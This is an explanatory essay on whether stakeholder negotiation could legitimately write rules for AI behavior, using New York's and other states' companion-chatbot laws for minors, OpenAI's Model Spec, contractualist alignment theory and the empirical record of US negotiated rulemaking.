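# Stakeholder negotiation as a way to write rules for AI behavior

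## What would it mean to negotiate the rules for how an AI behaves?

In stakeholder negotiation, representatives of the people a rule will affect bargain over its text until they agree. A stakeholder is any person or group whose interests the rule affects, whether or not anyone represents them. US federal agencies have used a formal version, negotiated rulemaking, since 1983, on subjects such as airline pilots' rest hours and asbestos in schools. Written rules now also govern how AI systems behave, and the companies that build the systems draft most of these rules. It is an open question whether negotiation could produce such rules, and whether the people living under them would have good reason to accept the result. Most of the evidence comes from outside AI.

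New York, for example, has set rules for how companion chatbots, programs for ongoing personal conversation, may talk with minors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on October 28, 2026, as ABC News reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) requires operators to keep twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature away from users under 18 from January 1, 2027. The chatbot may not suggest that it is human or has emotions. It may not flatter the child, offer "personal opinions", ask unprompted questions about the child's feelings or encourage secrecy. It also may not use anything the child told it about health or private matters more than twelve hours earlier, or in any earlier session. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and can add features to the list by regulation.

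People could reasonably disagree about that twelve-hour limit. A chatbot that forgets a child's troubles overnight has less information it could use to manipulate the child, but it also won't know that the child talked about self-harm last week. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require operators to have escalation procedures for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. A chatbot that cannot use earlier sessions would have trouble detecting repeated signs.

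Teenagers and their parents are the obvious stakeholders, but adults have a stake too, because an operator must check a user's age before offering any of the restricted features. The Business Council of New York State, in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, objected to an earlier version of the bill partly for this reason. It also argued that students from lower-income households, who use AI tools in place of private tutors, would suffer most if operators withdrew the tools. A California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September similarly requires operators to determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors, as Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*.

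A small group settled the wording of the New York bill. Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed it with the attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, an advocacy group for children, according to the New York State Senate. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reported that the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, spoke of significant opposition from tech and business groups. In other states, the industry has helped with the drafting. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that tech companies were trying to write safety rules that would exempt some of their key products.

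OpenAI had already written its own principles for how ChatGPT should treat users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes the extra care the model should take with romantic roleplay, self-harm and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behavior. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft, and OpenAI decided what to do with the advice.

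### Rules for the chatbot and rules for the company

The New York list and OpenAI's principles are both behavior specifications, which are written texts that set out how an AI system should act. People use them to train the system, test it or hold its maker to account. As a rough guide, a text is a behavior specification if someone who read all of a chatbot's conversations could tell whether the chatbot had complied with it.

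Many laws about AI fail that check because they regulate the company rather than the AI's behavior. California's SB 243, an earlier law on companion chatbots, does both. It regulates behavior by requiring the chatbot, when the operator knows that a user is a minor, to disclose that it is an AI and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The operator must also publish its protocol for handling suicidal users and report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. A company could meet these reporting duties even if its chatbot gave terrible answers. The audits and risk assessments that California added in September 2026 are also duties of the company, although an auditor may need a behavior specification to audit against.

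Connecticut's law is harder to classify. Tobey and colleagues explain that an operator there may not offer a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. This makes the operator answerable for what the chatbot could do, even if no such interaction has occurred.

Many of the "AI rules" that stakeholders have negotiated cover what companies must disclose, document or audit, rather than how an AI should behave. These agreements are evidence that the parties can agree about AI, but weaker evidence that they could agree on what a chatbot should tell a lonely fourteen-year-old.

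Behavior is also hard to put into words. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that several of New York's categories are broadly worded or undefined, which leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Most teachers sometimes praise a pupil's essay, for example, and a developer has to decide how much praise a model may give before its flattery breaks the law.

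At the end of 2026, AI companies and legislatures write most of the rules for AI behavior. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, publishes a document that it calls a constitution. Twelve US states had passed companion-chatbot laws by September 2026, according to Tobey and colleagues. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, put the number of state chatbot safety bills at nearly 100 and warned that a patchwork of state laws would burden developers without protecting children.

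OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a fairly full account of how the company writes rules for AI behavior. The Model Spec combines hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, with defaults that they can, and includes short examples of compliant and non-compliant answers to the same request. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, dozens of employees have contributed text, and public comments have led to many revisions. Final approval belongs to "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders", meaning people from OpenAI's own departments. OpenAI reports that they can often reach real consensus once they write the tradeoffs down precisely. This is encouraging evidence for the drafting method, but these people all work for the same company, and the teenagers and parents affected by the rules have no vote.

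### Bargaining, and three things that resemble it

In a negotiation, the parties bargain over the text and each can withhold agreement. Bargaining works because parties care about different things to different degrees. On the New York rule, a parents' group might accept a memory longer than twelve hours if the developers accepted a flat ban on encouraging secrecy. How hard each side can push depends on what it gets if the talks fail. A developer that expects the legislature to impose a strict ban has reason to concede a good deal, while one that expects no law can wait.

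Consultation lets people comment on rules, but the drafter still decides what the rules say. The American Psychological Association's review of OpenAI's draft was consultation, and so is the public comment period on a government regulation. Comments may change the text a great deal, but only if the drafter finds them persuasive or fears the consequences of ignoring them.

In a citizen panel, an organizer picks members of the public by lottery, gives them time and expert briefings, and asks them for a recommendation. Unlike negotiators, panelists have no constituents and nothing to trade on anyone's behalf. Their claim to represent the public is based on the lottery, while negotiators' claim is based on a connection to the people they speak for.

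Aggregation combines people's answers by a formula, such as a majority or an average, without requiring a meeting. For example, a company could ask ten thousand people whether a chatbot should remember a teenager's secrets. This reaches far more people than any committee can, but it treats their answers as fixed, so nobody learns that the other side would compromise on secrecy if it got its way on memory. Companies have begun to gather public input in ways like these, and real processes often mix them.

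In a 2017 recommendation, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, advised agencies to use written comments to collect information from a wide range of people and meetings for two-way exchange. It reserved advisory committees for when an agency wants collective advice, and suggested negotiated rulemaking for when it wants a proposal based on consensus.

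### How negotiated rulemaking works

US agencies usually make regulations through notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency drafts a proposal, publishes it, takes written comments and issues a final rule. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Negotiated Rulemaking* (2006) that the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs this process, does not specify how the agency should develop its draft or whom it should consult first. By the 1970s, reformers were complaining that the parties spent their effort building a record for a lawsuit. In a 1979 essay, the legal scholar Peter Schuck suggested "structured bargaining" under an agency's supervision.

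The lawyer Philip Harter turned the idea into a workable procedure in a 1982 report for ACUS. Harter proposed that representatives of the interested parties, including the agency, negotiate the rule face to face. Harter argued that a regulation these parties supported would have a political legitimacy that other regulations arguably lack. ACUS endorsed the procedure the same year but labeled it experimental, according to *Reg Neg Redux* (Schuck and Kochevar, 2014). The Federal Aviation Administration was the first to try it, in 1983, for a rule on pilots' flight and rest time. Congress gave the procedure a clear legal basis in the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990 and made the Act permanent in 1996. Agencies have used it for only a tiny share of their rules.

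The steps below follow the U.S. Congress' *The Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1996* (1996). The Act governs federal agencies, so it would not apply to New York's attorney general or to OpenAI, though either could choose to follow the same procedure.

An agency can begin by hiring a convener, a neutral person who finds out which interests the rule would significantly affect and whether negotiation is feasible. The convener asks the people affected what worries them and reports to the agency, which must release the report to anyone who requests it. For a chatbot rule, someone would have to discover at this stage that pupils without private tutors have a stake.

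The head of the agency then decides whether negotiation is in the public interest, and has to consider seven criteria:

1. whether there is a need for a rule;
2. whether it will significantly affect a limited number of identifiable interests;
3. whether the agency can probably assemble a balanced committee of people who can adequately represent those interests and will negotiate in good faith;
4. whether the committee will probably reach consensus within a fixed time;
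5. whether the procedure will avoid unreasonable delay;
6. whether the agency has the resources and will commit them;
7. whether the agency will use the consensus as the basis of its proposal, as far as its legal obligations allow.

The second criterion looks the most awkward for AI. Congress defined an "interest" as multiple parties that have a similar point of view or that a rule is likely to affect in a similar way. A broad reading would treat all the teenagers in a state as one interest, even though a teenager who uses a chatbot for algebra needs different things from the rule than one who talks to it every night about wanting to die. If a convener separates them, there will soon be more groups than seats on the committee.

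If the agency goes ahead, it publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and where appropriate in the trade press. The notice lists the affected interests, the people the agency proposes to represent them, and the schedule. Anyone who will be significantly affected by the rule, and who believes that none of the proposed representatives will represent them adequately, has at least 30 days to apply for a seat or nominate someone else. Applicants must show evidence that they are authorized to represent the parties they claim to speak for. Schuck and Kochevar regard this right to apply as an important safeguard against an agency that overlooks or shuts out an affected party. However, it mainly helps people who read the Federal Register and belong to an organization that can authorize them, so few fourteen-year-olds could use it. The agency may also reject an application.

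The committee normally has no more than 25 members, although the head of the agency can allow more to balance the membership. At least one member represents the agency, with the same rights and responsibilities as the others. Members pay their own expenses unless they certify that they cannot afford to take part and the agency finds their participation necessary.

A neutral facilitator chairs the meetings, helps the members negotiate and manages the minutes. The agency nominates the facilitator, but the committee must approve the nominee by consensus. If the committee rejects every nominee, it chooses its own facilitator. Nobody who represents the agency on the substance of the rule can serve as facilitator.

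For these committees, the U.S. Code defines consensus as "unanimous concurrence among the interests represented", unless the committee agrees on a different standard, such as general but not unanimous support. By default, every interest represented has a veto, and so does the agency. If they all agree, the committee sends the agency a report with the text of a proposed rule. If they don't, the committee may report the points they did agree on, and any member may attach a separate statement. Some committees negotiate only the main terms and leave the drafting to the agency.

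The agency still has to publish a proposed rule and take comments on it from everyone, including people who had no seat on the committee. It may also depart from what the committee agreed, since the law does not require it to publish a rule just because a committee proposed it, as ACUS explains in its overview, *Negotiated Rulemaking Act*. A federal appeals court went further in *USA Group Loan Services v. Riley* (1996), a case about student-loan companies. It held that promises an agency makes during the negotiations are unenforceable, and it described the whole procedure as merely consultative. Harter criticized the decision as a disappointment.

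The court had a point, though, because the agency can still write a rule after a member's veto has stopped the committee from reporting a consensus. By the definitions above, negotiated rulemaking is therefore a real negotiation over a recommendation, within a process that is formally still consultation. The veto's power depends on how much the agency wants an agreement. A chatbot company that convened its own users and critics would be in the same position as the agency, unless it committed in advance to adopting the result.

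### Five tests

Harter promised that negotiated rules would be more legitimate, faster to write and less likely to lead to lawsuits, and critics objected. Five tests based on his promises and their objections apply to any negotiated rule, whether it concerns asbestos or chatbots.

Representativeness is how fully the negotiators cover the interests of the people a rule affects, and how accountable they are to those people. A group can do well on one and poorly on the other. For example, Common Sense Media may cover the interests of New York's teenagers very well, but teenagers can't vote its leaders out.

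Capture occurs when an organized interest controls what a rule says at the expense of others the rule affects. One critic quoted by the Congressional Research Service called negotiated rulemaking "a corporatist abdication of public authority to private interests". Capture is also a danger without negotiation, as Google's part in drafting chatbot bills suggests, so it is more useful to compare how much capture occurs with negotiation and how much would occur without it.

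Negotiation takes time and money from the participants as well as the agency. ACUS acknowledged that it can take more resources than ordinary rulemaking, at least in the short term. A trade association can send a salaried lawyer to every session, while a parent may have to take unpaid leave to attend. Making the group more representative also takes more time and money, since each extra seat adds another person to convince and, under the default standard, another veto.

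Durability is how long an agreed rule stays in force and in use before somebody reopens it, replaces it or has it struck down. Durability is unusually hard to achieve for AI rules because the products change quickly. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behavior no more than three months ahead of its current models. If a committee needed a year to agree on rules, the products they were written for might no longer exist.

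The last test is whether the finished rule leads to lawsuits, resistance to enforcement or renewed political fights. Congress expected negotiation to reduce all of these, but committee members are still free to fight the rule afterwards. The Safe Buildings Alliance, which represented former makers of asbestos products, sat on the committee for the Environmental Protection Agency's rule on asbestos in schools and then sued to overturn the rule. Other committee members, including the National Education Association, defended the rule in court and won in 1988.

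## Why would agreement among the affected parties make a rule legitimate?

Harter thought that a regulation would gain political legitimacy if the interested parties supported it. Whether he was right depends on what "legitimacy" means. Arkush, writing about US administrative law, ties the ordinary sense of the word to public perceptions of legality, propriety and efficacy, and says the question arises because unelected officials exercise substantial public power. The people who write a chatbot's rules are also unelected. Calling such a rule legitimate could mean that the parties consented to it, that the procedure was fair, that the wider public accepts the result, or that someone with legal authority adopted it.

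Negotiation is best at securing consent. When a committee reaches unanimous consensus, every interest represented on it has agreed. But consent covers only the people who gave it or authorized someone to give it for them, and some people give it more freely than others. *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Freeman and Langbein, 2000), which draws on interviews about rules at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), reports that small, poorly funded groups feared that staying out of a negotiation would seriously damage their interests. They felt pressure to join even when they would have preferred the ordinary procedure, which takes less time and effort.

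A negotiation can also be a fair procedure, if the people running it are careful about who takes part, who has the relevant information and who chairs the meetings. Fairness and consent don't always go together, since a convener could leave out everyone likely to object and then get unanimous agreement from the rest.

Public acceptance is harder to get because most people who live under a rule never attend the talks. Early advocates of negotiated rulemaking largely used the attitudes of the most directly affected interest groups as a proxy for the public's. Freeman and Langbein define legitimacy as acceptability to those involved in developing the rule, and negotiated rules did better than ordinary ones by that definition. They concede that this does not make a rule fully legitimate, since people outside the talks might reject a result that participants like. They knew of no study that had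 tried to measure such disagreement.

Stakeholders can't give a rule legal authority by agreeing on it. New York's attorney general can add features to the list of unsafe chatbot behavior because the legislature granted that power. OpenAI can adopt almost any lawful rules for ChatGPT because ChatGPT is its product, but that gives a teenager no particular reason to think the rules are fair.

### The contractualist case for negotiated AI standards

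*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, and that all relevant stakeholders should negotiate and agree on those standards. The paper calls this position contractualist, after the family of moral theories that base principles on agreement.

Developers train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they will rate higher, and the developer trains the chatbot to score well on those predictions. Developers often describe this as aligning the model with human preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the description is mistaken, because the raters judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would personally enjoy it. So the chatbot is already learning a standard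 for how an assistant should behave, and somebody has to decide what that standard is.

The right standard depends on the role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A good assistant should recognize that it may not know what a person wants, leave hard choices to that person, respect the person's values as well as the immediate request, and refuse to harm others. Role-specific standards would help with the two teenagers described earlier, one who uses a chatbot for algebra and one who uses it to talk about wanting to die, because a tutor and a companion could have different rules about memory. But a general-purpose chatbot may play both roles in the same evening.

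An obvious alternative to negotiation is to add up what everyone wants. The economist John Harsanyi gave this approach a mathematical basis. Suppose that every person, and the AI system too, has preferences that satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and that they all share the same beliefs. Suppose also that the system must prefer one outcome to another whenever every person does. Harsanyi proved that the system's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the individual ones:

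*U*(x) = w₁*U*₁(x) + w₂*U*₂(x) + … + wₙ*U*ₙ(x)

*U*ᵢ(x) is the value of outcome x to person i, and wᵢ is that person's weight. Harsanyi argued separately that the weights should be equal.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt the assumptions because many people can't rank every pair of outcomes, and there is no agreed scale for comparing one person's gain with another's loss. They also object on political grounds that no developer with a realistic chance of building a system that serves everyone impartially has an incentive to do so.

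Even a simple count of answers can go wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a developer who asks users whether they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most say yes, but following the majority would override the writers who own the stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might instead get a veto, on the principle that people should respect one another's reasonable claims. A negotiating committee that requires unanimity protects minorities in a similar way, but less selectively, because it gives a veto both to a writer with a serious claim and to a company that would merely prefer not to spend money.

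Participants in a negotiation also don't need to be impartially benevolent. A developer can join for selfish reasons if it expects to do better under a shared standard than without one. The parties don't have to settle every detail of training either. People who would never agree on a ranking of all possible outcomes might still agree that a chatbot shouldn't encourage children to keep secrets from their parents.

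Agreeing to terms doesn't by itself make them fair. The philosopher David Gauthier and the economist Ken Binmore developed theories on which it may be enough that everyone gains relative to a fair starting position and that some symmetry conditions are met. John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon set a stricter standard, roughly that people must be able to justify the terms to one another as reasonable persons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards this stricter view, on which each stakeholder is owed a justification that none could reasonably reject.

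If the stakeholders can't agree, the paper suggests training AI systems on norms that they *would* agree to. Some reliance on hypothetical agreement is unavoidable, since no actual agreement can cover every situation, and it also saves a lot of negotiating. If an AI system has little effect on outsiders, each party can run its own. Disagreement is more dangerous when a system substantially harms others. For those cases, the paper mainly offers the hope that the parties will at least negotiate minimal safety standards.

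A hypothetical agreement is not consent, though. If OpenAI works out what rule parents and teenagers would accept and trains ChatGPT accordingly, no parent or teenager has agreed to the rule or had a chance to refuse it. The rule could still be good and well justified, but it would rest on OpenAI's judgment about what other people would say under fair conditions, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in the answer.

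Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that their proposal needs institutions that do not yet exist, such as democratic bodies with legitimate authority over AI systems and new ways to bring stakeholders' interests together. If AI is to follow standards that "we" would endorse, they write, "we had better make sure that a 'we' exists to endorse them". The paper shows why a fair agreement would be valuable, but not that any existing group could make one. Teenage chatbot users, for example, have no assembly or union that could bargain for them.

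### Does bargaining replace the search for the public interest?

The legal scholar William Funk argued in articles published in 1987 and 1997, which Schuck and Kochevar quote at length, that agreement was the wrong foundation for a regulation. He accepted that negotiated rulemaking complied with the letter of the law, but objected that an agency is supposed to reason from evidence to find the rule that best serves the statute's purposes. In his view, the agency in a negotiation sinks "to the level of a mere participant", and the parties can adopt any rule they all accept as long as the statute allows it.

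Funk also thought negotiation corrupts the reasons an agency gives. In a negotiation over wood stoves, he wrote, the parties used data and scientific analysis as bargaining chips, and the EPA then published an explanation presenting the bargained terms as its own reasoned conclusions. *Is Consensus an Appropriate Basis for Regulatory Policy?*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, raises a related concern about accountability, that consensus-building turns officials into facilitators or negotiation partners when they should be making decisions in the overall public interest.

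If New York's developers had accepted a flat ban on encouraging secrecy in return for a 48-hour memory limit, a parent who asked why the limit was 48 hours would deserve an answer about children, but the real reason would be that the developers got it in exchange for the ban. This would also be hard to justify under the demanding kind of contractualism, since a parent outside the talks could reasonably ask for a better reason. A defender could reply that the trade is a justification because each side gave up something it cared about less, so the two rules together may protect children better than anything else the parties would have accepted. This reply works only if the negotiators' priorities resemble those of the children and parents.

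Susan Rose-Ackerman, another legal scholar, was skeptical of consensus in a 1994 article, *Consensus Versus Incentives*. According to Coglianese's *Assessing Consensus* (1997), she suggested that the widespread benefits claimed for negotiated rulemaking were largely speculative. Schuck and Kochevar credit her with noticing that negotiated rulemaking resembles corporatism, in which large organizations such as unions and employers' associations shape policy through continuing talks.

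The "incentives" in the title point to a different way of regulating. Farber's *Revitalizing Regulation*, a review of one of Rose-Ackerman's books, describes an approach that focuses on designing better mechanisms for carrying out policy. Under marketable pollution permits, the standard example, the government caps total pollution and firms trade the right to emit, so nobody has to negotiate over the equipment in each factory. A rough equivalent for chatbots would make developers pay for harm to young users and let the developers decide how to prevent it. That would avoid a negotiation over memory limits, but someone would still have to decide what counts as harm and how much developers should pay for it, and people disagree about those questions too.

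Evidence that negotiation works well in practice would not fully answer either critic. Coglianese studied whether it saved time and prevented lawsuits, and notes that even if it did both, people might still reject it over concerns about representation and government accountability.

### The defenders' reply

Schuck and Kochevar reject Funk's objections because a negotiated rule still has to pass the same checks as any other. The agency must decide to adopt it, the public can comment on it, and people with standing can challenge it in court, where judges give it no extra deference for having been negotiated. If these checks are good enough for ordinary rules, they argue, a negotiated rule can't be worse and is likely to be better. They also think Funk's picture of ordinary rulemaking is partly idealized, because an agency's official reasons often conceal a deal among interest groups. A formal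 negotiation, they argue, at least shows the public who the most influential parties are.

Other defenders point out that anyone who is turned down for a committee seat can still watch the meetings, as Freeman and Langbein explain. Congress also still controls the agency's budget and top appointments, which gives officials a reason not to hand the decision to the committee.

This reply depends on the agreement not being binding. In the student-loan case mentioned earlier, an Education Department official had promised to follow the negotiated consensus unless there were compelling reasons not to. Judge Richard Posner wrote that this sounded like "an abdication of regulatory authority to the regulated". He added that enforcing such promises would make the public's comments irrelevant, since the agency would already have committed itself. An agency therefore can't fully assure the negotiators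 that it will adopt their agreement and also give everyone else a real chance to change it.

Even without a binding promise, the comment period may be a weaker check on a rule after a successful negotiation. Morriss (2019) observes that negotiation works by drawing at least the leading interest groups away from the public process. In an ordinary comment period, a trade association and an advocacy group each have a motive to find mistakes in the other's case. That motive largely disappears once they have signed the same text. A parent who objects alone has to find the kind of engineers and lawyers that organized groups already employ.

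Courts can't fully repair this either. Schuck and Kochevar note that the Act bars judicial review of how an agency sets up a negotiating committee. Someone the agency left out can challenge the finished rule, but can't ask a judge to review the committee's makeup.

The later stages still seem to matter. Freeman and Langbein report that activity after the proposal stage changed the EPA's negotiated rules, mostly in minor ways but sometimes substantially. They also found that the agency abandoned negotiations or departed from the agreed text often enough to suggest that it remained independent. So Schuck and Kochevar are probably right that negotiation need not displace the agency's judgment, but "can't be any worse" seems too strong, because negotiation can weaken one of the checks.

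The reply is much weaker for rules that a company negotiates about its own chatbot. OpenAI may invite comments on its Model Spec, but it doesn't have to follow the procedures that bind a federal agency, and courts don't review its drafting decisions as they would an agency's. Funk's objection is weaker here too. No legislature delegated public power to OpenAI, so the company has no public authority to abdicate by bargaining with its critics. A negotiated text might easily be better than one its employees wrote alone, but its legitimacy would have to come from the quality of the agreement, with much less help from public institutions.

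### How the no-agreement outcome shapes the deal

The quality of an agreement depends heavily on what each party gets if the talks fail. In a made-up example, a developer and a child-safety group are choosing among three possible chatbot rules, and each scores every rule according to its own interests.

| Rule | Developer | Child-safety group |
|---|---:|---:|
| Strict | 2 | 9 |
| Middle | 5 | 6 |
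| Weak | 8 | 3 |

Each party compares a rule only with the score it would get without an agreement, and it refuses any rule that would leave it worse off. So we don't need to assume that a point is worth the same to both parties.

Suppose first that no law is expected. If the talks fail, the developer carries on as before and gets 7, while the group gets 1. The developer refuses the strict and middle rules, which would give it only 2 and 5. Only the weak rule benefits both, giving the developer 8 and the group 3.

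Now suppose that failed negotiations would lead to a long legislative fight that neither side wants, leaving each with 4. The developer would refuse the strict rule, which gives it only 2, and the group would refuse the weak rule, which gives it only 3. The middle rule gives them 5 and 6, so it is the only one that leaves both better off than the fight would.

Finally, suppose the legislature will impose a near-total ban if the talks fail, leaving the developer with 1 and the group with 8. The group now refuses the middle and weak rules. Both sign the strict rule, which gives the developer 2 and the group 9.

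In every case, the three rules and the parties' opinions of them are the same, and both parties consent and end up better off than they would have been without a deal. The results differ only because the cases differ in what would have happened if the parties had not agreed.

Finer compromises would weaken this effect but not remove it. Suppose the parties could also draft rules anywhere between these three, with scores that still added up to 11. If the parties would score (7, 1) without an agreement, the developer won't accept less than 7, so the group can get at most 4. If they would score (4, 4), the group can get anything from 4 to 7. If they would score (1, 8), the group will get at least 8. A skilled facilitator might help the parties find the best deal within one of these ranges, but a change in the law could move them to another range.

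This is the gap between an agreement people actually make and one they would make on fair terms. In the first case the group may sign the weak rule rationally, yet still have a legitimate complaint about its position when the talks began. Gauthier and Binmore's approach would require that position to be fair, and we can't tell from the scores whether it is. Even (4, 4) isn't fair merely because the numbers match, since the two parties measure their points on different scales. To judge fairness, we have to know where each party's strength comes from. If the developer can walk away because it can keep harming children without consequences for itself, that seems a poor basis for a legitimate rule. If it can walk away because its product is harmless, its refusal seems reasonable. And if the group is strong because an elected legislature is ready to act, some of the pressure on the developer comes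 from voters.

Who convenes the talks also matters. If talks convened by a federal agency fail, the agency can usually write its own rule, so both sides bargain with a public official's likely decision in mind. When a company convenes talks with its critics, failure normally leaves the company's existing policy in place. Unless a law or a lawsuit threatens that policy, the critics' position is close to the (7, 1) case.

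### Teenagers who are not party to the talks

The table has no column for teenagers. The child-safety group's score may be a fair guess at teenagers' interests, but a rule can raise both scores in the table and still make some teenagers worse off.

Suppose a developer and an advocacy group compromise on a rule that lets a companion chatbot remember a teenager's tastes but requires it to forget anything about health. The developer keeps a feature that brings users back, and the group wins a privacy protection it has wanted for years. But a boy who told the chatbot last week that he was cutting himself now has a companion that remembers his favorite band and not that he is in danger. He didn't consent to this trade, and he might have rejected it if someone had explained it to him.

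His parents' agreement would not settle whether the rule is legitimate. Parents make many decisions for their children, and a legislature may have good reasons to let them make this one, but the interests of parents and teenagers can conflict directly over secrecy. A girl who is afraid of her father may need a chatbot to keep what she tells it private, while another teenager's parent may simply want to know what is going on.

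Rawls and Scanlon's approach offers a teenager who is absent from the talks more than the two-party example does, because a rule can be justifiable to someone who had no part in writing it. The negotiators would have to ask whether she could reasonably reject the rule, and not just whether the group would sign it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that the people most exposed to a harm tend to know more about its effects, which is a practical reason to ask teenagers themselves. But someone still has to raise the question during the talks and be prepared to hold up a deal over the answer.

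In negotiated rulemaking, the job of representing people outside the organized groups would mostly fall to the agency. Freeman and Langbein note that the committees consistently lack a representative of the general consumer or the median voter, unless the agency counts as one. If agency officials accept whatever the other members will sign, as Funk feared, then no one on the committee is responsible for the teenagers whom the organized groups have overlooked.

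## Were negotiated rules faster, and did fewer end up in court?

Supporters of negotiated rulemaking also promised that it would save time and keep agencies out of court. These claims are easier to check than whether it makes rules legitimate. Lee Thomas, then head of the EPA, wrote in 1987 that negotiation had shortened the work on every rule the agency had tried it on. In 1993 the National Performance Review, the Clinton administration's government efficiency project, reported that negotiation had saved the EPA up to 18 months per rule. It also reported that only 20% of the agency's negotiated rules ended up in court, compared with 80% of its rules in general. Congress heard similar claims before it made the Negotiated Rulemaking Act permanent in 1996. A year later Coglianese published the first systematic check and found neither benefit.

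### How Coglianese counted

Coglianese searched the Federal Register for announcements of negotiating committees and added any others ACUS had listed. By the end of 1996, agencies had announced 67 negotiations. They had abandoned 13 before a committee reached consensus, 19 were still pending, and 35 had produced a final rule. Those 35 made up 0.07% of the 47,603 final rules that agencies published from 1983 to 1996. Even in 1996, the busiest year, only seven of 3,762 final rules came from negotiations.

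Coglianese measured the time from when an agency announced that it intended to form a committee until the final rule appeared. The 35 rules took an average of 835 days, with a median of 651. The Coast Guard took 179 days for its rules on drawbridges over the Chicago River. The EPA took 2,528 days, nearly seven years, for rules to protect farmworkers from pesticides, after one of the parties walked out of the negotiations.

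The best comparison with ordinary rules came from the EPA, which had finished 12 negotiated rules, more than any other agency. Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong had found in 1992 that substantial EPA rules took 1,108 days on average, while four negotiated rules averaged 778 days. The National Performance Review relied on this difference of eleven months. Coglianese found that all 12 negotiated rules averaged 1,013 days, which reduced the difference to about three months. If the EPA had also issued its three pending negotiated rules at the end of December 1996, the average would have risen to 1,129 days, slightly longer than for ordinary rules.

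To compare lawsuit rates, Coglianese first had to find out how often people sued over ordinary rules. Members of Congress and scholars had repeated for years that 80% of EPA rules ended up in court. The figure came from speeches by William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the agency, and his former staff told Coglianese it was only a ballpark estimate. Court and agency records gave much lower rates. From 1987 to 1991, the EPA issued 1,568 rules and faced 411 cases, a rate of 26%, in the federal appeals courts, where people must bring most challenges to its rules.

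The 26% challenge rate covers many minor rules that the EPA would never negotiate. Coglianese therefore also counted challenges to significant national rules under the Clean Air Act and the main hazardous-waste law. From 1980 to 1991, 77 of 220 such rules (35%) were challenged in court. Six of the EPA's 12 negotiated rules (50%) were challenged.

### Did negotiation save time?

Harter replied in 2000 in *Assessing the Assessors*. He used different start and end dates, left out a negotiation that the parties had abandoned, and calculated that negotiation cut rulemaking time by about 32%.

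Such choices change the average a lot, as the dates Coglianese published show. If we leave out the farmworker rule because its negotiation broke down, the average falls from 1,013 days to 876 for the remaining 11 rules. Another slow rule covered equipment leaks in chemical plants. Its committee gave notice of its last open meeting in July 1990, but Congress then amended the Clean Air Act, and the EPA folded the rule into a much larger one that it finished in 1994. If we also stop the clock for that rule in July 1990, the average falls to 750 days. This is 32% less than 1,108 days, the same saving that Harter reported.

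The difference in start dates has the opposite effect. Kerwin and Furlong counted from when a rule entered the EPA's internal tracking system, which for negotiated rules happened before the public announcement. Four negotiated rules appear in both studies, and they took 778 days counted from the internal date but 647 counted from the public announcement. The last column of the table adds the difference, 131 days, to every average. This is a rough correction because the gap may have been longer or shorter for the other rules.

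| EPA rules | Average days from public announcement | Estimated average from internal start |
|---|---:|---:|
| All 12 finished negotiated rules | 1,013 | 1,144 |
| Those 12 plus the three pending, as if finished in December 1996 | 1,129 | 1,260 |
| The 12 without the farmworker rule | 876 | 1,007 |
| The same 11, with the equipment-leak rule ending in July 1990 | 750 | 881 |
| Kerwin and Furlong's average for EPA rules | n/a | 1,108 |

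The most favorable count still shows a saving of about 20%, but that depends on removing the slow cases from only one side of the comparison. Congress also changes the law during ordinary rulemakings, and Kerwin and Furlong's average includes any resulting delays. The medians, which are less sensitive to a few very slow rules, are nearly identical. The median negotiated rule took about 874 days from the internal start on the most favorable count, compared with 872 in Kerwin and Furlong's study.

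Whether to leave out the farmworker rule depends on what we want to measure. If it's how long a successful negotiation takes, we should leave it out, since the EPA had to finish the rule without full agreement. But an agency deciding whether to negotiate doesn't know if the talks will succeed, so it needs to know how long a rule takes once it decides to try, including the risk that someone walks out. For that purpose, Coglianese was right to include the farmworker rule, and his averages even favor negotiation because they exclude the 13 abandoned efforts.

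In *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (2001), Coglianese replied that Harter had "disregarded basic standards for empirical research" and that none of the criticisms undercut the original findings. Schuck and Kochevar reviewed the dispute more than a decade later and thought many of Harter's objections concerned specific cases and did not amount to a comprehensive answer. But they also had doubts about Coglianese's evidence on how long rulemaking took, because all of it came from the EPA and the samples were small.

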